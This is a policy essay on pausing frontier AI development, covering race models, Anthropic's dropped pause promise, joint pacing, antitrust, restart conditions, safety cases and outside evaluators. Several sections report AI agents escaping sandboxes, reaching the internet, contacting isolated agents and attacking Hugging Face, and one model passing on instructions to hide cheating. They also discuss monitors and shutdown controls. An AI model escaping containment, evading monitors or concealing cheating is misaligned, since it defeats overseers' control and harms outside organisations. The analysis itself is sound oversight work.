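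If the careful lab stops for six months and the rival does not, the rival gets there first and the risk doubles to 20%. If the rival stops too, the careful lab stays ahead and the risk falls to 6%. The pause is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the rival joins in is greater than

(*r* − *c*) / (*r* − *p*)

where *r* is the risk if the rival is first, *c* is the careful lab's risk without a pause, and *p* is its risk after one.

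| Risk if the rival builds it first | Chance of the rival joining needed to justify a pause |
|---|---|
| 10% | Any chance at all |
| 12% | 33% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 40% | 88% |

A lab that considers itself much safer than its rivals has the least reason to pause alone. But every lab may think this about itself, as the legal researcher Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* If the labs are about equally careful, even a small chance that the others will follow is enough reason for one to pause.

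A larger lead also helps. A lab nine months ahead could stop for six months, reduce the risk to 6% and still finish first, whatever its rival did. With a three-month lead, it could stop for just under three months and reduce the risk to about 8%, if safety work progressed steadily.

The assumption that only the first system matters is questionable. Suppose each lab's system carries its own separate risk, whichever comes first. If neither lab pauses, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). If only the careful lab pauses, the chance falls to about 25% (1 − 0.94 × 0.8), so pausing helps even if the rival never stops. To justify carrying on, the careful lab would have to use its lead to reduce the rival's risk from 20% to about 16% or less, which it might do by publishing safety research, setting an example or influencing the law.

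### What race models assume

Economists disagree about how much the danger of AI restrains the race to develop it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion. In its model, a player who waits does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, because the other player's failure would ruin both. The severity of the disaster therefore has no effect on when a player deploys the technology. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, waiting keeps both sides alive as long as each can retaliate. The paper's result depends on the assumption that one player's restraint does not reduce the risk, which is false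 if each system adds its own risk.

Other researchers think the labs or countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side would pause if it were sure the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would gain by cheating even with that assurance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and finds that either situation could arise. Which one does depends on the gap between the countries, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about the technology.

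*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who had fallen behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's previous behaviour. A pause might therefore encourage a rival to be careful, but a lab that fell behind by pausing might take more risks afterwards. Companies have far more at stake than people playing a game, so the experiment is only suggestive.

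### How Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Many people took this as a firm promise to pause if necessary, whatever competitors did.

The promise always had an exception, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

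On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and removed the promise. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish regular risk reports, and pursue public safety goals that it does not treat as binding. Protecting the most capable models from thieves backed by powerful states is now a recommendation for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone.

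An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
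| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises covers a close race against careless competitors, which is probably the most dangerous situation, so Anthropic could go ahead in that case. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, would have to approve if Anthropic relied heavily on the argument that rivals were creating similar risks anyway. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't know which situation it is in.

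Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on all developers. It argued that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made little sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

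Anthropic also blamed governments for moving slowly and putting economic competition first, which added to the problems of ambiguous tests and safeguards that no company could build alone.

Another problem with the old policy, according to Williams and Freund, is that a company has a reason not to declare a model dangerous if doing so would require it to pause. They thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to maintain a promise it would not keep, and they welcomed the new risk reports.

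Williams and Freund's first reaction was negative, and some of their concerns remained. Breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny, so Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks now that the promise is gone. Eleven other companies have similar policies and might now weaken theirs. Williams and Freund also argued that a company that blames a lack of collective action should push harder for regulation. Anthropic could also have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of investment in safety.

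The new policy also omitted the old one's references to cyberattack, an ability the old policy had listed as under assessment. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its skill at cyberattack.

By the end of May Anthropic had revised the policy three more times, reaching version 3.3. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports. None of the revisions restored the promise to pause. Freedom to pause is much weaker than a commitment to do so, although Anthropic did pause that summer.

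### The case for stopping alone

Supporters of a pause by one lab think it could change what rivals and governments do. A leading lab might stop improving its models for three months, let outsiders check that it had stopped, and ask the others to join. Competitors that are far behind would have little time to catch up. The pause would also be more convincing than a written warning alone, because the lab would be giving up something valuable.

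Rivals have previously copied steps less demanding than a pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic encourages such copying through hiring. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies often then take more interest in the practice.

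It is less clear that rivals would copy an expensive pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks no lab could be confident that the others would follow. However, that request came from outside the labs, and no leading lab has tried a long pause of its own.

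Governments may respond to a pause more readily than rival labs do. Axios credits the disclosure of Mythos Preview's abilities with pushing the Trump administration into an "unprecedented role" as the industry's gatekeeper. But Anthropic had specific evidence that the model could find serious software flaws. Politicians might dismiss a pause that was based on a vaguer worry, and a company that lost its lead might not get another chance to warn them.

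A short interruption may do a lab little commercial harm. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. By September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race. But the suspension affected customers' access, and a halt to research could do more lasting damage.

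Some critics think Anthropic's reliance on the competition argument is dangerous. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the promise Anthropic had dropped in February. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

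This charge does not refute Anthropic's argument that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead than with someone else. In the two-lab example, the careful lab is not safe, since it runs a 10% risk of catastrophe, but it may still be better for that lab to be first. The charge is stronger when applied to Anthropic's effect on the race. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so the company may be increasing the pressure it cites as its reason for not stopping.

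Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would recognise this, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

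### From lone pauses to joint pacing

In the summer of 2026, many people inside the labs began asking for a way to slow down together. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of 28 July asked the US government to help develop the tools for this. It said that each company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories wanted the option to "buy time" to deal with security, oversight and new risks, but did not say when that option should be used.

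OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. An early count that Mowshowitz quotes suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was notably absent. By early August the number of signatories had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

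The signatories disagreed about what should come next. One OpenAI employee thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another opposed stopping. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the wording was too soft. He said officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

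On 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused both his former employers, Anthropic and OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives", Amodei went further than the letter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Two things changed his mind: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

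1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several levels of ambition for the third step. The easiest would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and the next easiest would be shared testing before release. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder, and a full pause would be the most ambitious.

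OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised to admit outside evaluators too. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought "the direction is correct" but the details needed work. Admitting outside evaluators, which does not require anyone to slow down, was the only step that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted at once.

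President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* He also said "whoever wins AI wins". The White House nevertheless moved somewhat closer to Amodei's position that month. It set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and its voluntary accord with AI companies encouraged measures similar to his first step.

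### Checking that rivals have slowed down

An agreement is useful only if each participant can tell whether the others are complying. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the delay between a company's internal use of a new AI system and the system's release. It finds that a longer delay makes cheating more attractive, because a company can build a larger lead before its rivals respond.

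The New Indian Express compares this problem with arms control. The 1963 treaty on nuclear testing banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It did not ban underground tests, which they could not detect that way. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites can count. But a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

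The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators inside a company could check the "nuts and bolts" of training and safeguards. Such access makes an agreement among American companies more practical than one with China, unless both countries admit inspectors. The evaluators would still need a clear definition of what the companies had agreed to slow down.

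### Antitrust law

American competition law makes it risky for labs to agree to pause together, but a lab that pauses alone faces little of this risk. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever the reasons for them. A court could decide that an agreement to stop developing models is an agreement of this kind.

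Felstead points out that the features that make a pause credible also make it look more like an illegal agreement. Companies would need to commit to the pause, notify one another, allow checks and punish cheating. A shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another's products.

Courts might not accept safety as a defense under antitrust law. In the 1970s a professional association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Court rejected this argument as an attack on the law's basic purpose. A court might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but companies would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

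Felstead suggests that federal agencies could issue guidance on when a joint pause would be acceptable. A law requiring companies to stop at set thresholds would be simpler, since companies obeying it would not be conspiring. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of steps a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators, but it does not settle whether rivals may agree to limit the pace of development.

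In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs on 4 September to work together. They thought coordinating the pace of development was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But their request does not protect the companies in court if they are sued for cooperating, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

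### China

Even if American companies could legally slow down together, Chinese developers might continue. Amodei warns that if the United States greatly restrained its AI and China broke an agreement to do the same, China could become dominant. He therefore wants to combine pacing with tighter controls on chips and measures against "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

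How long a lab can safely slow down depends partly on how far China is behind the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated in December that China's best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The full gap may be larger, because American labs have stronger models that they have not released.

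These figures allow a joint pause of a few months, but not one of several years. The lead might shrink by less than the length of the pause, since Chinese developers who rely on distillation would have fewer new American models to learn from. A moderate speed limit would also give up less of the lead than a complete stop.

Amodei's plan asks China to cooperate while trying to keep it behind. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. According to The New Indian Express, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a model to suggest that a country that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips. Sharing evidence about accidents might therefore do more to bring about an agreement than tighter chip controls, although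 the controls could still gain time if no agreement were possible.

### Protecting the leaders

Critics also suspect that leading companies want rules that protect their position. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted such accusations when Amodei called for stricter regulation in June. Karpf pointed to Anthropic's planned stock market listing and questioned whether the industry should police itself. The economist George Stigler had argued decades earlier that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit.

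A joint slowdown could keep today's leaders ahead. Amodei says it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes companies more willing to take part, but it is a good reason not to let them write the terms. The rules would be harder to use against small competitors if they applied only to the most capable models or set safety standards that a newcomer could meet.

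Companies that profit from a slowdown may still be right that one is needed. Pausing alone would be stronger evidence of sincerity than calling for joint rules, because the company would bear the losses itself. But a company might also refuse to pause alone because it sincerely believes its rivals are more dangerous.

### Acting alone in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some work in 2026 without waiting for their competitors to agree to do the same. OpenAI's training pauses totaled 25 days. Even if they had stopped all its progress, it would have lost less than a third of a three-month lead. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the pauses and remained one of the leading developers, so labs appear to be able to pause for this long without losing their position.

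Those pauses were also partly in the companies' own interest. A lab whose agents break into other organisations' computers may face lawsuits, angry customers and new restrictions, so it gains from fixing its containment whatever its rivals do. A pause of several months to reduce a risk that falls mostly on other people would be a harder test, and neither company has tried one.

Formal promises did not reliably predict the companies' actions. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause but still stopped some of its training. OpenAI still had its written commitment to halt development at the Critical level but halted only part of the work on Astra.

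Little evidence suggests that either company stopped because the other had. But OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search for similar incidents. A lab that pauses alone may therefore influence its rivals more by publishing what went wrong than by pausing, since they can check whether they have the same fault.

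## When should work restart, and who decides?

A pause can end on a set date or when developers meet a condition. A date is easy to check, and a company that agrees to stop for six months knows roughly what it will lose. But the danger may remain when the six months are over. A condition can address the danger directly, but someone has to judge whether developers have met it, and nobody knows how long the pause will last.

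Suppose researchers need six months on average to fix a fault, and their chance of success at any moment is the same however long they have already worked. If the pause lasts exactly six months, they will finish in time in about 63% of cases, and developers will restart with the fault unfixed in the other 37%. If the pause lasts until the researchers succeed, it will often end sooner, but one time in twenty it will last more than a year and a half.

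### Six months, consensus or proof

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts would check that labs followed the protocols. The letter did not explain what should happen if they were not ready by September.

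The six-month limit would have been easy to check, but the safety protocols that labs were meant to develop together in that time would have been much harder to finish. No lab paused, so nobody found out how far they would have got. Six months would almost certainly have been too short in 2023, since in September 2026 OpenAI still called rigorous safety cases for training an "aspirational north star".

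A short deadline can still be useful if people are willing to extend it. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop some of their experiments for 60 days, after two laboratories had made bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Governments needed longer to write rules for the work, so the researchers extended the pause to about a year and ended it only for countries that had settled their rules.

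The Future of Life Institute dropped the date in October 2025, when it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The world could conceivably meet both conditions, but the statement named nobody to decide when it had.

A survey could measure agreement among scientists, but the result would depend on who took part. Many of the researchers who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, and those companies would profit from a finding that work could restart. Someone would also have to decide how much disagreement to accept. If 10% of experts still expected a catastrophe, people would disagree about whether that was a consensus or a good reason to wait.

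Polls or parliamentary votes could show public support. But the statement did not specify whose support would count, and superintelligence built in one country would affect people everywhere. OpenAI has accepted a similar condition for AI that improves itself without human direction. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, the company thinks the decision must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". OpenAI therefore concedes, at least in principle, that a lab should not make this decision alone.

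The campaign group PauseAI sets the most demanding condition. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* rejects the 2023 letter's six-month timeframe and proposes resuming development when "building provably safe AI becomes possible". The pause would cover any large, general model expected to be more capable than GPT-4, which includes every frontier model today.

Taken literally, this condition may be impossible to meet. Mathematicians can prove that a program matches a precise description, such as never writing to a forbidden part of memory. But nobody has a precise description of "harmless to people", and a proof would hold only if its assumptions about the outside world were true. Researchers have a better chance of proving narrower properties, such as that a program can't escape its sandbox, though even those proofs assume that the hardware works as designed.

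PauseAI also gives a looser version of the condition, a broad consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. It would let regulators approve some training runs during the pause, so that researchers could keep learning from larger models. It recommends stating the restart condition clearly, partly because Bostrom has worried that a pause could become a permanent taboo. To prevent that, the condition would also need to be achievable.

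### How two pauses in biology ended

In July 1974 a group of scientists led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. These experiments often used a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and researchers feared an altered strain might escape and spread. Berg's group had no power to enforce the request, but scientists seem to have complied.

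About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They sorted the experiments by estimated risk and matched each level to a degree of containment, without first showing that the experiments were safe. Low-risk work could restart in ordinary laboratories, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and bacteria weakened so they could not survive outside. A few experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines for the research it funded, and relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested that the risks were lower than people had feared.

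Most of the people at Asilomar had a professional interest in restarting the research. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted their own say when Harvard planned a high-containment laboratory there in 1976. The city council halted the riskier work for several months while a board of residents, most of them not scientists, heard evidence from both sides. The board recommended allowing the research with some safeguards beyond the federal ones, and the council made those safeguards law in February 1977. People without a stake in the research reached a workable decision on a technical question in well under a year.

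A later pause took much longer to end. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It planned to commission a study of risks and benefits and then adopt a policy. The pause stopped 21 projects, and the NIH let ten of them resume early as exceptions.

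The government ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual projects. Before the health department funds an experiment that could create a more dangerous pandemic virus, a panel considers whether the benefits justify the risk, whether a safer method exists and whether the laboratory can do the work safely. Critics objected that the government kept the reviewers' names and reasoning secret. In 2019 the journal *Science* reported that the government had approved two bird flu projects without announcing it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to some of this research until a stricter policy was ready.

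Both pauses ended once there was a procedure for deciding which experiments could go ahead and under what protection, even though no one had proved the research safe. An AI pause could end the same way, with low-risk training restarting first, and this seems more achievable than consensus or proof. But the US government could easily enforce its rules in biology because it funded much of the research, whereas companies fund frontier AI themselves. AI is also harder to contain than weakened bacteria because it could search for flaws in its containment.

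### How OpenAI and Anthropic restarted

When OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models in September, it decided to restart only after fixing the gap in its defences and testing them further. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the tests found that its agents had escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed on 1 October.

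A search for flaws can go on indefinitely, so a condition like this one needs a rule for when to stop. One option is to count failed attempts. If agents try to escape *n* times without success, and the attempts are independent, a lab can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 failures the rate could still be 0.3%, or 30 escapes in 10,000 training tasks. After 100,000 failures it would be at most 0.003%, or fewer than one escape on average in the same number of tasks. OpenAI has not published such a target. The calculation holds only for models no better at escaping than the ones tested, so a lab would have to repeat the tests as its models improved.

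One restriction stayed in place after the restart. Business Standard reported that OpenAI would block internet access during frontier training until it feels its safeguards are adequate, so the ban's end depends on OpenAI's own confidence. The company had set a similar condition in August, when it held back its largest planned RL run until smaller runs produced more evidence of alignment. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers whose work did not meet the new requirements would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes to get there".

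OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. During research, when the company knows least about a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As more people get access, it relies more on alignment and on controls in the product. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether its combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach.

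Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model works as an agent needs an approved safety case. Raj also notes that if Control Room, the company's system for stopping jobs, breaks down, it refuses every request for output, so jobs stop by default. However, Control Room cannot check whether the reasoning in a safety case is sound.

Anthropic restarted its work piece by piece. Each team it had moved to security in the spring had its own exit criteria, so a team that finished early did not have to wait for the others. RL environments needed a new certificate before they could go back into training. After July, Anthropic resumed outside cyber tests with new conditions for its partners, including a continuous monitor that can end a test if the model exceeds its permitted scope.

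This approach makes a pause less disruptive and gives each team a reason to finish its repairs. But Anthropic has not published the exit criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how strict they were. Such criteria also cover only the problems someone thought to include. Anthropic's security effort, for example, had largely overlooked evaluations.

### What a safety case contains

The nuclear, aviation and rail industries have used safety cases for decades. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The table applies these parts to a training run like the one that led to OpenAI's September pause.

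| Part | Question it answers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What counts as safe enough? | The model must not affect systems outside the lab |
| Argument | Why does the run meet the objective? | The model cannot reach the internet, and monitors would catch an attempt |
| Evidence | Why believe the argument? | Results of tests in which agents tried to escape |
| Scope | When does the argument apply? | This model, in this environment, with these tools |

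A developer may argue that the model can't cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to try. The first claim becomes harder to defend as models improve, so developers have to rely more on safeguards and alignment.

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 list what a safety case for reinforcement learning (RL) should cover. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove exercises that reward cheating. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop training if that rate reaches a set level. They should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and have monitors that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines apply only to RL training, so a developer could follow all of them and still let its staff use a model with weak controls.

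A safety case can fail because one of its assumptions is false. In September, OpenAI's case assumed that the model had no route to the live internet. A good safety case states such assumptions explicitly, which helps people see what went wrong when one fails. It can also set a restart condition in advance, because the developer should not resume until the assumption is true again or the argument no longer needs it.

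Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose a lab has four safeguards, and each misses one dangerous action in ten. If the misses are independent, all four fail together only once in 10,000 cases. But if a single weakness disables all four in 2% of cases, they fail together about 200 times as often. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for an imaginary company and lists the possibility of a shared failure as an unresolved objection of high importance. The case depends on four properties being sufficient together, which is true only if no shared fault can defeat them all. Another unresolved objection is that the case does not cover harm that arises without the model hiding anything.

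A system can be safe while objections to it remain open, but people may stop taking those objections seriously. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had left about 40% of the hazards open. An AI lab under pressure to restart could make the same mistake by writing its safety case to justify a decision it has already made.

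### Who decides inside the company?

A safety case is more useful if someone other than its author can reject it. At OpenAI, a group of safety leaders advises, the company's management decides, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that the committee can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, but that power does not necessarily cover restarting a training run. OpenAI says its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" by the advisory group, which does not guarantee a review.

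Each additional review of a halted project is another chance to restart it by mistake. Suppose a lab reviews the project every month, and each review has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval within a year is 46%. With a review every three months, it is 19%. A lab can reduce this problem by holding another review only after the team shows what it has changed.

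Management can also change the condition for restarting. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the overall risk does not rise. A competitor's carelessness might then allow a team to restart without meeting the original standard.

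### What companies have promised

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, compared the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One or two researchers proposed the scores, and two others checked them for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%.

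One criterion was whether a company had a clear policy to stop development if it could not achieve the required safeguards, and not to resume until it could. Four companies scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less.

| Company | Score on halting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | Does not cover withdrawing a model already in use |
| Anthropic | 50% | Weaker wording on halting deployment than on halting training |
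| Meta | 50% | Applies only if the model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe |
| xAI | 50% | Says only that it "may" shut a system down |

Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy. The score was based partly on a promise to pause that Anthropic has since dropped, so the company would probably score lower today.

The frameworks are even weaker on what would end a halt. No company scored above 10% for giving a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that attempts to trick the model succeed less than 1% of the time. OpenAI scored 10% on describing how secure a model's weights would have to be. A company that stopped under one of these frameworks would therefore have to set its conditions for restarting during the halt, when it had the strongest reason to choose easy ones.

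The scores measure companies' written frameworks, and a company could behave better or worse than its framework suggests. The benchmark is deliberately demanding. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall but was not among the top scorers on halting.

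### Did Anthropic follow its reporting rule?

Vague wording has already caused a dispute over Claude Mythos Preview. A policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 required it to publish a discussion of a model's risks if it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report. It also had to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and Anthropic published its discussion 42 days later, on 7 April.

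*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a critique posted online, argues that the company probably broke the rule on public deployment. Anthropic appeared to count the limited release announced on 7 April as a public deployment, but many of its launch partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The policy did not define "public deployment", so Anthropic might reply that the earlier access was too restricted to count.

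The critic is less sure that Anthropic broke the 30-day rule. The 30 days began only when Anthropic "determined" that the model was covered, and the policy set no deadline for making that decision. If Anthropic made it after 8 March, or never did, it was not late. It is also unclear what counted as a "significant" risk, since Anthropic had rated the overall risk as very low but higher than before.

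The critic thinks the delay mattered little for catastrophic risk, but worries about whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist. The same gaps would do more harm in a pause rule, because a lab that must stop only after it "determines" that a model is dangerous can continue by postponing that decision. A better rule would count time from an event that outsiders could verify, such as the first day of internal use.

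### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders can check a restart condition only if they can see the evidence, and developers have not always volunteered it. In September OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected model behaviour and published the first six. In one case, an unreleased model had passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI and hide cheating. But The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that the company had acknowledged some incidents only after others reported them.

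Amodei and Altman had both promised that month to admit evaluators with access similar to an employee's. In October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given such access to six METR staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, on more restrictive terms:

| Organisation | What it will assess | Main limit |
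|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
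| Goodfire | Problems in training runs, by examining the inside of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to hide a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how a redaction or a missing confirmation affects its conclusions. These terms give Apollo some protection against pressure, and the work could reveal real faults. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four organisations good choices but argues that the access falls well short of Altman's promise. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired agree, and think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

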